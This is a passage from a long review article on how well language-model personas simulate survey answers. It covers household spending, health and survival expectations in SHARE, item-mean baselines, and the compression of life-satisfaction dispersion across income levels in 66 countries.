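The measure can even give flattened answers a better score, as exact accuracy did in Ziaei's test. Suppose a large group of people fit the same description and their answers follow a bell curve. Giving everyone the middle value produces an average error of 0.80 standard deviations. Drawing each answer at random from the same curve would reproduce the group's variety but raise the average error by 41%, to 1.13 standard deviations. If the trees' 0.811 were the best achievable score, a simulation that drew its answers this way would score about 1.15, which is worse than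 the no-change guess.

The trees score better partly because they aren't trained to reproduce this variety. Huang and colleagues trained them to minimise absolute error, which is lowest when the prediction is the median. Asked about a 10% rise in income, trees that had little information about a household would predict about 5%. If they did this for everyone, the simulated population would spend less than a third of what real people say they would. The trees would still score better than the language models, which overstate total spending.

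The job-loss task includes households with and without a job loss, so a researcher could calculate how much more food spending fell in households that lost a job, once from the real answers and once from the predictions, and compare the two results. This would need far more than 200 households, because food spending varies a lot for other reasons, but Huang and colleagues have released their data and code.

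### Training on household data and averaging 16 answers

Huang and colleagues also tried to improve two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and the larger Qwen3.6-27B, by fine-tuning them (training them further) on 100,702 real observations. To reduce computation, they kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights. They took the training examples only from the 18 ordinary tasks, so they could use the event tasks to test whether what the models learned carried over to shocks they hadn't been trained on.

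They then took 16 answers from the model for each household and averaged them, or used a majority vote when the answers were categories. The table gives relative errors on the numerical tasks.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Event tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, no extra training | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned, average of 16 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
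| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned, average of 16 | 0.87 | 1.03 |

On the ordinary tasks, a model small enough to run on a good personal computer went from much worse than the no-change guess to slightly better than Fable 5.1. The trees still did best, with 0.84.

The gains carried over only partly to the event tasks, although Huang and colleagues say that they generalise. The small model's error fell from 1.43 to 1.13, which is still worse than assuming that households don't respond at all. Fine-tuning made the larger model worse on events, and averaging only brought it back to about where it started. The small model's category predictions improved more convincingly, with macro-F1 on the event tasks rising from 0.25 to 0.33, close to Fable 5.1's 0.35. A policymaker considering a new kind of payment would still get better numerical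 predictions from Fable 5.1 without extra training.

Averaging answers helped the fine-tuned models much more than the others. It cut their errors on the ordinary tasks by 10% to 13%, compared with 1% to 3% for the same models before fine-tuning. For Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaging two answers changed the error by less than half a percent, probably because the two answers were nearly the same.

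The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning taught the Qwen models to vary their answers as real households do. That would make a single answer less accurate, as it was for the larger model, but the average of many more accurate. Similarly, an earlier section described how training on a small sample of human answers made simulated beliefs more varied. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy but not how much the answers varied, so this remains a guess, but they could easily check it with the 16 answers they already have.

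If the guess is right, averaging removes variety that a simulated survey needs. Averaging 16 independent answers shrinks the random variation to a quarter of its size. Majority voting has a similar effect on categorical answers because rare answers seldom win, and it lowered the fine-tuned small model's macro-F1 on the event tasks from 0.33 to 0.31. A researcher should average to get the best forecast for one household, but keep the 16 answers separate to simulate a realistic population.

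Fine-tuning also improves predictions for a population more than predictions for individuals. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark of behavioural-science tasks by Jin Huang and others, it improved the match to the overall distribution of human answers by 46% to 63%, but predictions for individual people by only 4.0% to 12.3%. A fine-tuned model could therefore learn how many households would cut back after a job loss and still be poor at predicting which ones would.

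## Health, life expectancy and retirement among older Europeans

The models in HouseholdBench were poor at predicting which households would change. Including more about each person in the persona might help. Health is a good test of this, because two 67-year-olds with the same income can have very different reasons to expect a long life. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) tried it in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* with the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which has interviewed people aged 50 and over roughly every two years since 2004.

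### Two personas for each person

Garzón and colleagues used interviews from 2021 and 2022 with people in France, Germany and Spain to write two personas for each person. The demographic persona lists seven facts: country, age, sex, employment, marital status, years of education and how easily the household makes ends meet, a proxy for income. The detailed persona adds the person's other answers, about 175 in all, on subjects such as illness, mood, savings and family. One detailed persona describes a 54-year-old German who rates their satisfaction with life at 8 out of 10 but often feels left out of things.

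The model then answered 15 questions, each for roughly 1,000 to 2,000 people. Five were about retirement and money, and ten were about health, work and well-being. For each question, the researchers deleted only the person's real answer from the persona. As a benchmark, they trained a small random forest on real answers to the same question, an advantage the language model did not have.

SHARE's privacy rules did not allow the use of commercial models, so the researchers ran Qwen3 14B, a small open-weight model, on their own computers. Stronger models might do better. In an exploratory comparison of local models, those with higher scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning tended to predict people's survival expectations more accurately.

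### Total variation distance

Huang and colleagues used total variation distance to compare one person's probabilities with a model's, and Garzón and colleagues use it to compare whole populations. Suppose 100 people rate their health, and 20 say it is poor, 50 fair and 30 good. Of their 100 simulated counterparts, 5 say poor, 75 fair and 20 good. The counts differ by 15, 25 and 10, a total of 50. The total variation distance is half of that as a share of the 100 people, or 0.25, so a quarter of the simulated people would have to change their answers for the totals to match.

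The distance does not depend on who gave which answer, so the researchers also measured how well the answers matched at the individual level. They used correlation for numerical answers and F1 for categorical ones, with more weight on the categories that more people chose.

Total variation distance works badly for answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Garzón and colleagues sorted these answers into 50 bins, each about two points wide. If every real person answered 70, the distance would be 1, the maximum, whether every simulated person answered 67 or 0. People also tend to give round numbers to such questions, while the model could give any number. A large distance can therefore reflect rounding as much as a difference in beliefs.

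### The chance of living to a given age

SHARE respondents estimate their chance, from 0 to 100, of living to at least a certain age. That age depends on how old they are now, and is 80 for a 67-year-old.

Both kinds of persona gave overly optimistic answers. Garzón and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that instruction-tuned models score high on well-being questionnaires. Answers from demographic personas clustered around 30, 50 and 80, while those from detailed personas formed a smoother curve that was too high. Both reproduced the fall in people's stated chances with age.

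The evidence on optimism is not entirely consistent. In a separate check of answer formats, the paper describes the model's average as too low, whether the model could give any number or had to choose a multiple of ten. That check also covers a question about working past 63, which the remark may fit better, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two statements.

The distances for the survival question are 0.47 for demographic personas and 0.44 for detailed ones, but the bins are so narrow that these distances are weak evidence about optimism. The correlations with real people's answers are more informative. They are 0.44 for demographic personas, 0.50 for detailed personas and 0.54 for the random forest, so they explain 19%, 25% and 29% of the variation, respectively. The roughly 170 extra answers in the detailed personas, many of them about health, therefore added about six percentage points.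 With Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, the distribution of survival answers barely depended on the persona.

Garzón and colleagues also conclude that the simulation misses people with very low or very high expectations, but one of their tests would give this result for any imperfect predictor. They sorted people into low, middle and high groups by simulated answer and averaged the real answers in each group. The simulated "low" group will include some people who really answered 60 or 70, which pulls its average up. The "high" group's average is likewise pulled down by people whose real answers were lower.

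They break the survival answers down by age but not by health, so the results don't show whether a simulated 67-year-old with heart disease expects a shorter life than a healthy one, or whether the difference is as large as among real people. SHARE records diagnosed illnesses, so they could make this comparison with the answers they already have.

### The other fourteen questions

The table gives the results for all 15 questions. Lower distance and higher individual match are better. The individual match is a correlation for the two questions about chances and for life satisfaction, and F1 for the rest.

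| Question | Distance, demographic | Distance, detailed | Individual match, demographic | Individual match, detailed | Individual match, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to a given age | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chance of working full-time after 63 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Most important period when planning savings | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
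| Willingness to take financial risks | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Sum on compound interest | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Own health | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Own memory | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Memory compared with last interview | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Sad or depressed in the last month | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Needs help reading medical instructions | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
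| Vigorous physical activity | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Satisfaction with job | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Computer skills | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Making ends meet | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Detailed personas matched individuals better on 14 of the 15 questions and tied on the other. They also came closer to the real distribution on 12 questions, and the average distance fell from 0.42 to 0.28. The random forest still matched individuals better than the detailed personas did on 11 questions.

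The improvement was largest for the questions about medical instructions and self-rated health. For sadness or depression, the detailed personas better identified who had felt low, but the overall simulated shares were no closer to the real ones. A health ministry could more safely use such a simulation to rank people by risk than to estimate how many are depressed.

Nearly all the demographic personas gave the correct answer to the compound-interest question, €2,420. Real people often made mistakes or said they didn't know. Detailed personas made a few more errors than demographic ones, such as forgetting to add interest on the interest, but were still far more accurate than real people. Someone relying on these answers to design pension leaflets would greatly overestimate what readers understand.

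Garzón and colleagues also repeated an American study of retirement saving among 270 workers, using personas from another survey. In the original, the link between saving and willingness to take risks depended on how much people thought about the future and knew about finance. According to the paper's abstract, only the detailed personas reproduced this interaction. Those personas did produce statistically significant interactions, but the one between risk and thinking about the future had the opposite sign, −0.09 instead of 0.13. The simulated workers were also too predictable, since the regression explained 85% of the variation in their saving, against 59% for the real workers.

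### How much the average answer explains

A model can score well at simulating people without using any information about them. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separates each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If the average on a 100-point scale is 60 and Anna answers 75, her deviation is +15. A model that predicts 62 for Anna is off by 13 points, while predicting 60 for everyone would be off by 15 in her case. The model looks useful but captures only 2 of the 15 points by which Anna differs from the average.

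They applied this to predictions from four earlier projects. One was *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions and repeated some of them weeks later. It reported that simulated answers were 71.7% accurate, about 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers.

The average answer in the table always comes from other participants, so it contains no information about the person. The last column is the squared correlation between people's real and predicted deviations.

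| Data | Model | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, average answer | Deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Twin-2K-500* | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Later studies of the same panel | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| 2016 American election survey | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 210 social-science experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer did better in all four cases. Comparing against it is a fair test of whether personas add anything, but the average can't replace simulated respondents, because researchers need real answers to the question to calculate it.

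Some of each deviation is random, and no model could predict that part. The repeated questions show how large it is. If an answer consists of a stable part and fresh noise each time, the two occasions share only the stable part, so:

> correlation between the two deviations = variance of the stable part ÷ (variance of the stable part + variance of the noise)

The correlation was 0.612, so a perfect predictor could explain about 61% of the variation. The GPT-4.1 mini personas explained 5.3%. Of those 61 percentage points, 6.4 come from a general tendency to give high or low answers. The other 54.8 are specific to the question, as when someone with moderate views on most things is unusually worried about medical bills. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of this question-specific part, and the model recovered about a tenth.

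Richer personas did help predict the deviations, though from a very low starting point. The later studies of the same panel come from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), in which Peng and co-authors found detailed personas hardly more accurate than demographic ones. When Ahn and colleagues rescored its predictions, the share of deviations explained rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. Going from demographic facts to the full record thus doubled the share explained but barely changed the accuracy score.

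The records contained more predictive information than the model used. A standard linear regression on the same records explained 9.0% of the deviations in the later studies and 15.4% in *Twin-2K-500*, although it also learned from other participants' answers to each question. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1 in the later studies. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier answers raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but most of the added spread did not match real differences between participants, and the question-specific variation it recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7.

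### A Dutch panel and a German one

Two studies of European panels reach different conclusions about richer personas. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel whose members answer both yearly questionnaires and one-off surveys. They built personas for 500 people at a time from answers given before 2023, then predicted those people's answers from 2023 onward.

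They tried four kinds of persona. The simplest contained 34 background facts, and the next added a written profile of up to 1,500 words based on the person's earlier answers. The other two also included the earlier answers most related to the questions, one choosing them by shared words and the other by similarity of meaning. The table shows GPT-5.4's results with the related answers chosen by meaning. The distance is related to total variation and, like total variation, is 0 when two distributions match.

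| | No personal facts | Background facts | Plus profile | Plus related answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly questionnaires: exact matches | 47.8% | 50.7% | 52.1% | 53.1% |
| Yearly questionnaires: distance | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| One-off surveys: exact matches | 44.5% | 44.6% | 45.5% | 45.2% |
| One-off surveys: distance | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Personal information brought the overall distribution of simulated answers much closer to the real one, and most of that gain came from background facts alone. It barely improved predictions for individuals. Jia and colleagues also grouped real and simulated people by the similarity of their answers, and the two groupings had little in common. The personas did best on family, politics and religion, and worst on subjects that depend on lived experience and self-assessment, which seem to include how people feel about their health.

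The German results are much more favourable. In the test by Kinzinger and Hartmann, using the full record instead of basic demographic facts raised accuracy by an average of 5.2 percentage points and the correlation across people by about 0.22. In one setup with Qwen 3, accuracy was about 65% with an empty persona, 70.6% with demographic facts and 76.2% with the full record. The spread of Qwen's answers averaged 99% of the spread in the human answers.

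Ahn and colleagues object that Kinzinger and Hartmann never compared their personas with the average answer. This is a good objection to the accuracy figures but not to the correlations, because giving everyone the average answer can't produce any correlation across people. The highest correlation, 0.59, must therefore reflect real information about individuals. It is three times the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found.

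Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German panel holds more useful information per question, but their choice of test questions probably matters at least as much. They randomly split 911 questions from the same 2023 interviews, putting 728 in the personas and keeping 183 for the test. They removed near-duplicates, but a persona could still include a person's rent when the test question was about the size of their flat. About two-thirds of the test questions were about migration, housing, work or income, and under 4% were about attitudes and personality. Many facts about a person's housing or job can be inferred from other facts about them.

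Jia and colleagues made such shortcuts harder. They predicted answers to yearly questionnaires using only one-off surveys, and answers to one-off surveys using only yearly questionnaires. The persona for a yearly question therefore never contained the person's answer to that question from a previous year. They also predicted later answers, by which time some people's views or circumstances had changed. The scoring differs too, because Kinzinger and Hartmann give partial credit for near misses and Jia and colleagues count only exact matches.

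Jia and colleagues found the personas most accurate on questions where most people give the same answer. Kinzinger and Hartmann agree that these questions are easy to predict, and found that extra detail raised accuracy by only 2.2 points on the easiest third of questions, compared with 8.6 points on the hardest third. Extra detail helps more when a person's answer differs from the usual one.

### Inferring the effect of poor health or copying a related answer

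If a persona lists a heart attack and the survey question is about the chance of living to 80, the model has to connect illness with survival. If the persona also includes the person's remark that they don't expect to live much longer, the model only has to repeat it. The answer and the score can be the same in both cases, but only a model that connects illness with survival could predict how expectations will change after a diagnosis that no survey has asked about yet.

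Several results suggest that closely related answers account for much of the accuracy of simulated respondents. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Hwang and co-authors in which three past opinions close in meaning to the question worked as well as demographic facts, ideology and 16 random opinions combined. In *Twin-2K-500*, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of question-specific variation on ten questions about support for policies and 0.4 points on the other 29, although real people's answers varied by similar amounts in both sets. The personas may have contained more material closely related to the policy questions, though Ahn and colleagues can't rule out that the model used the other information badly.

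The SHARE results can't separate the two routes, because Garzón and colleagues removed only the question itself. Someone's rating of their own health is easy to guess from their answers about illnesses and energy. Garzón and colleagues did remove ten overlapping arithmetic questions when they compared the personas with a separate European survey on financial literacy. They could easily do the same for health by leaving diagnosed illnesses in the persona, deleting every answer in which the person judges their own health or future, and seeing how much of the 0.50 correlation remains.

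### Adding an illness to an unchanged persona

The most direct test would be to add a new illness to a persona, change nothing else and ask again about the chance of living to a given age. No published study appears to have done this. *Do AI Personas Grow?* has personas live through chronic illness but then measures their personality.

The study with the closest design changes other facts about the respondent. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) built personas from 263 Lithuanian employees, had 37 models complete questionnaires about their work, and then changed one field at a time. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real gap of 0.46 between the two groups. Switching education moved them by 0.33, against a real gap of 0.44, and switching gender by only 0.06. So models can respond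 to a single changed fact by a realistic amount, at least when the fact is as common in their training text as being a manager.

An illness might instead produce a stereotype. *The Average Patient* (2026) proposes that a model told of a condition and its severity will give the typical answer for that severity to every question. On a standard depression questionnaire that scores nine symptoms from 0 to 3, a simulated patient with moderate depression would score 2 on each, for a total of 18. Real patients with moderate depression total 10 to 14, with different mixtures of symptoms. If the hypothesis also holds for physical illness, every persona given heart disease would lower its estimated chance of living to 80 by about the same amount, regardless of age, habits or temperament.

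SHARE could provide a real-world benchmark because it interviews the same people repeatedly and records their diagnoses. Researchers could take people who reported a new heart condition between two waves and measure how much their stated chance of survival changed compared with others of the same age. They could then add the condition to personas based on the earlier wave. Those personas would still include the person's old health rating, perhaps "very good", which a real patient might revise after the diagnosis. Running the test with and without that rating would show how much it affects the model's answers when the new diagnosis contradicts it. Researchers could also ask the same pairs of personas to estimate past inflation, to test whether bad health news affects those estimates too, as it did after emergency-room visits in Denmark.

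## Income and life satisfaction in 66 countries

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) applies to income the kind of test that the previous section proposed for illness. It examines life satisfaction, which is a judgement rather than a forecast, and which the OECD's (2025) guidelines on measuring well-being class as a reflective assessment. The results still bear on simulated expectations, because life satisfaction also varies with people's circumstances and researchers simulate it with the same kind of persona. The study is unusually large, and it measures both how much people disagree and which groups disagree most.

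### The survey and the prompt

Powdthavee used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2017 to 2022, and kept the 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories who answered two questions. One asked how satisfied they were with their life as a whole, from 1 (completely dissatisfied) to 10. The other asked them to place their household on a ten-step income scale, from the lowest incomes in their country to the highest.

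Each persona listed just over 40 facts about a real respondent, such as age, country, education, job, recent hardship, trust in institutions and sense of control over life. Powdthavee removed the person's answers about happiness and life satisfaction. The personas also didn't include how people rated their own health, although in the European data behind *Answering the persona, not the person*, health was the second most useful fact for predicting real people's life satisfaction, after how well they felt they could live on their income.

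In September 2026, six models each gave one whole number for every persona. The prompt asked for a best guess, the answer the person "would most likely" give, so the answers were likely to vary somewhat less than real people's, as with Rillo's instruction to answer as a typical person might.

### Averages and spread

Among real people, average satisfaction rose by 0.217 points with each step up the income ladder. The rise was slightly steeper in all six models' answers. Their answers also varied much less among people on the same step. The table shows the spread within each step, averaged over the ten steps.

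| | Rise in average satisfaction per income step | Average spread within a step | Spread lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.217 | 2.17 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.240 | 1.64 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.239 | 1.02 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.249 | 0.98 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.284 | 0.95 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.262 | 0.90 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.256 | 0.86 | 60% |

Qwen slightly overestimates the average effect of income on life satisfaction and greatly underestimates the spread among people on the same income step, so its simulated answers include too few cases where a poorer person is more satisfied than a richer one. The average gap in satisfaction between step 3 and step 8 is about 1.1 points for real people, which is half the spread within a step. For Qwen it is about 1.4 points, which is one and a half times the spread within a step in its answers. If the answers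 followed bell curves, a person on step 3 would be more satisfied than a person on step 8 about 36% of the time in reality and about 14% of the time in the simulation.

Even a perfect predictor would lose some of the real spread in life satisfaction. In the European data, 31 facts about each person explained 22% of the variation, so a perfect predictor working from those facts would keep about 47% of the spread (the square root of 22%). Five of Powdthavee's models kept between 40% and 47%, which suggests that they lost about as much spread as a good predictor should. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys cover different countries and the World Values Survey personas contain different facts.

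By the same reasoning, Gemini's 76% may be too high. An older Gemini model, 2.5 Flash, also gave widely spread answers on life satisfaction in the European test, and the persona accounted for 92% of their variation. Feelings about income affected that model's answers far more than they affected real people's. Powdthavee doesn't test whether the newer Gemini has the same fault. Powdthavee also turned off reasoning for three of the other models but left Gemini's at its default, so the 24% can't be attributed to the model alone.

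### The size and the location of disagreement

The comparison so far has been about how much people disagree overall. Powdthavee's main question is which groups have the most disagreement within them.

Poorer people's ratings of their own lives vary more than richer people's. Klein Teeselink and Zauberman (2023), in *The Anna Karenina income effect*, found this in Gallup interviews with more than two million Americans. The share of people who were extremely unhappy fell as income rose, while the share who were extremely happy stayed roughly constant, so richer people's answers were closer together. In the World Values Survey, the spread of answers also narrows as income rises, but it widens again at the top income step.

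The raw figures make it hard to tell whether models reproduce this pattern. Powdthavee gives an example in which the spread among real people is 3 in a poorer group and 2 in a richer one, while a model's answers have spreads of 1.5 and 1. The poorer group's spread is one and a half times the richer group's in both cases. But because the model halves the spread in each group, the gap between their spreads shrinks from 1 to 0.5, and the model appears to miss half the pattern.

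Powdthavee therefore divides each group's spread by the average spread from the same source:

> normalised spread at step j = spread at step j ÷ (w₁ × spread at step 1 + … + w₁₀ × spread at step 10)

The weights w₁ to w₁₀ are the shares of real people on each step, and they are the same for every model. If the two groups in the example are equally large, the average spread is 2.5 for the real people and 1.25 for the model. The normalised spreads are then 1.2 and 0.8 for both, so the model's disagreement is distributed between the groups exactly as it is among real people, but it is half as large.

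Among human respondents, the spread of answers on the lowest income step was about 45% above the human average. It fell to about 15% below average on step 7 and returned to roughly the average on step 10. In all six models, the spread was also widest on the lowest step, broadly declined and then rose at the top. For Claude, the figures for the same three steps were 58% above its own average, 17% below and 22% above.

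Powdthavee summarised each profile with a straight line through the ten normalised values and measured the typical distance between a model's ten values and the human ones. The table includes two ordinary regressions, fitted to some respondents' actual life satisfaction and used to predict that of others. Lasso is a type of regression that drops facts that add little to the prediction.

| Predictor | Change in normalised spread per income step | Typical distance from the human profile |
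|---|---|---|
| Real people | −0.049 | |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.048 | 0.051 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.063 | 0.075 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.075 | 0.079 |
| Lasso regression | −0.037 | 0.079 |
| Standard regression | −0.037 | 0.081 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.046 | 0.100 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | −0.079 | 0.107 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.087 | 0.147 |

DeepSeek came closest, with a typical error of about 5% of the average spread, though it lost more than half of the spread. Gemini kept far more of the spread but located it less accurately. So a model's score on one property does not reliably predict its score on the other.

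Claude's slope is almost identical to the human one, but its profile fits worse than the regressions do. Its spread is too high on both the bottom and top income steps, and these errors nearly cancel when a straight line is fitted. GPT exaggerates how much of the disagreement is among the poor. A formal test rejected an exact match for all six models, so the phrase "largely preserve" in the paper's title is fair only for the broad shape.

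The regressions also understated the spread of answers, as statistical methods did with the Taiwanese voters, but they kept much of the pattern. They had one advantage over the language models, which were given no real answers from the sample, so it is impressive that DeepSeek, Gemini and Gemma did as well or better.

Powdthavee repeated the comparison for other circumstances. A ratio of two spreads is enough here, since any uniform loss cancels out. Among real people, the spread was 1.25 times as large for the unemployed as for people in work, and the models' ratios ran from 1.12 (DeepSeek) to 1.38 (Qwen). Real people who felt little control over their lives had 1.45 times the spread of those who felt a lot, and the models' ratios ran from 1.22 (DeepSeek) to 1.84 (GPT). All six models got the direction right for employment, control and education (where the real ratio was 1.23). But DeepSeek,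 the best match on income, understated the differences by employment and control.

### Changing income and nothing else

A model could give more varied answers for poorer respondents because it has learned of this pattern from published research and applies it when given a low income. Or the pattern could arise because poorer people's lives differ more in other ways and the model makes a separate guess for each person. Powdthavee ran an experiment on Claude to distinguish these explanations, using 2,000 respondents, 200 from each income step.

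In the first part, each respondent's persona appeared ten times, once with each income step and with everything else unchanged, which made 20,000 personas. Claude's average prediction rose by 0.154 points per step. The normalised spread had no linear trend (slope −0.001, margin of error about ±0.005), but it did form a shallow U, about 21% higher at the ends of the income ladder than at the bottom of the U.

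In the second part, Powdthavee deleted income from the personas and grouped the answers by the respondents' real income steps. The decline in spread barely changed, from −0.055 per step with income to −0.054 without it. When Powdthavee repeated this part with Gemini and DeepSeek, the decline remained but became somewhat flatter.

Both results would follow if a higher income added the same amount to every persona's prediction. Suppose three personas on step 3 get predictions of 4, 6 and 8, and moving any persona up two steps adds 0.3. The predictions become 4.3, 6.3 and 8.3, so the average rises and the spread stays the same. A model that answers in whole numbers would show this only across many personas. The spread within a step then depends on how much the personas differ in everything except income. People at the bottom of the ladder presumably differ more, since some have no job and little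 control over their lives while others have secure work and a stable home.

In the European test, adding up the separate effects of each fact about a respondent accounted for most of the variation in the language models' answers on life satisfaction. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a statistical model that did only this explained 92% of the variation, and one that also allowed the facts to interact explained 93%.

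Personal circumstances may interact more in real life than in Claude's predictions. Klein Teeselink and Zauberman attribute much of the decline in the spread of life satisfaction to health and unemployment having different effects at different incomes. If illness lowers a poor person's satisfaction more than a rich person's, giving everyone more money should bring their answers closer together, even if nobody's health or job changes. Claude's predictions show no consistent pattern of this kind, but the personas included no health rating, so the part of the mechanism that involves health could not appear.

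The test also has no human result to compare with, because the survey compares different people at one time. We can't use it to tell whether a pay rise would make the same 2,000 people agree more, or whether 0.154 is the right size for the average effect. That figure is smaller than Claude's 0.262 across the whole sample because the larger figure also reflects the jobs, schooling and security that tend to come with income.

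Some of the altered personas were also contradictory. If a respondent had chosen step 1 and reported recent hardship, the persona moved to step 10 still had that hardship and the same stated social class. The contradiction might affect a model's answers as well as the income, which could explain part of the U shape.

A researcher could simulate a recession by lowering every persona's income by two steps, which would lower Claude's average by about 0.3 points. But the personas would keep the jobs, savings and sense of control they had before, so the simulation would miss any increase in disagreement caused by some households losing much more than others. To capture that, the researcher would have to write the uneven losses into particular personas.

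The effect of leaving a circumstance out of a persona depends on what else the persona contains. *Answering the persona, not the person* tested this for life satisfaction with GPT-5-mini. When the researchers removed only how people felt about their household income, health became the leading influence, and a regression on the remaining facts explained a share of the variation 83% as large as before. When they removed income, health and work status together, the variance of the answers fell by more than four-fifths, and the share of personas giving the most common answer rose from 42% to 70%. Powdthavee's personas still included work, hardship and social class after income was removed, which is probably why the pattern survived.

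Among real people, the spread in life satisfaction fell most between the first and second income steps. Age, sex, marital status, education, number of children and country accounted for about a fifth of that fall in variance among real people, and for almost none of it in any model's answers. Personas that list only these facts and income, like many in earlier sections, would probably lose much of the difference in spread between the poor and everyone else.

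### The effect of wording

Claude's response to stated income can only be as accurate as the association it relies on, and an earlier study shows how loose such associations can be. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, invented pairs of experiences, such as listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion. They gave four models made-up research in which one experience in a pair raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it, then asked for predictions about people with experiences whose wording fell between the two.

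The predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 shifted smoothly with the wording, although the made-up research did not cover the in-between experiences. Swapping which experience was the good one reversed the shift. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions moved much less. These models are old, but the experiment is a reason for caution about unfamiliar events. A model may respond to a new kind of benefit cut according to which familiar phrases its description resembles.

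That study also found that its models understated the effect of income, whereas the 2026 models slightly exaggerated it. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier study held job, health, sense of freedom and other facts fixed, while the later figure compares average satisfaction on each income step without adjusting for anything. A model that gives income too little weight and unemployment too much could still show satisfaction rising steeply from one income step to the next, because poorer people are more often unemployed.

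### One answer per persona and self-reported income

Powdthavee can't separate differences between personas from random variation in the model's replies with only one answer per persona. The random variation is probably small. When GPT-5-mini answered the European life-satisfaction question three times for each of 1,000 personas, variation between runs made up 7.5% of the total variation.

The income measure is a bigger concern. People placed themselves on the ladder, and some people tend to choose the ends of any scale. They would cluster on steps 1 and 10 and also give extreme answers about life satisfaction, which would raise the spread of satisfaction at both ends whatever their actual income. They would also tend to give extreme answers to the persona questions, and a model could pick up the pattern from those. Iraq provides some evidence for this concern, since many respondents there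 gave nearly identical answers about income and satisfaction. Tax records like those in the Danish study would show how much of the pattern depends on actual income.

### Single countries and extreme answers

The match is weaker for individual countries. Without Iraq, an extreme outlier, the correlation between real and simulated declines in spread across 65 countries and territories ranged from 0.51 to 0.79, depending on the model. The models could therefore give some indication of which countries have the steepest declines, but a government interested in its own country would need better evidence.

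The models in the 2025 study also underestimated how much average life satisfaction differs between countries. After controlling for individual traits, actual country averages ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while the models' predictions were typically within half a point of the United States. The models missed the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru. They also predicted nearly the same effect of income in rich and poor countries, although income matters more in poor ones.

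Extreme answers matter most for policy. In *Study finds money can buy more than happiness* (King's College London, 2023), Klein Teeselink and Zauberman argue that raising the incomes of the poor could reduce the share of people at the lowest levels of well-being. A government acting on this would want to know how many such people there are. Powdthavee's models broadly identified the incomes at which very low and very high scores were most common, but often got the frequency of those scores wrong.

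Such errors are likely because the simulated answers vary less than real ones. On the lowest income step, the spread was about 3.1 points among real people and 1.4 among Claude's personas. If both groups averaged 5.5 and their answers followed bell curves, about 26% of the real people would score 3 or below, against 8% of the simulated ones. Someone relying on the simulation would identify the right group but underestimate its share of very unhappy people by more than two-thirds.

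Claude's simulated answers would need to be about 2.4 times as far apart to match the spread of the real ones. Stretching every answer around the overall average by that factor would also multiply the effect of income by 2.4, from 0.262 to 0.63 points per step, nearly three times the real figure. Stretching answers around the average for their own income step would not change the effect of income, but the wrong individuals would still be at the extremes. Both methods also take the factor of 2.4 from the real survey that the simulation was meant to replace.

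## Replacing a real survey or adding to it

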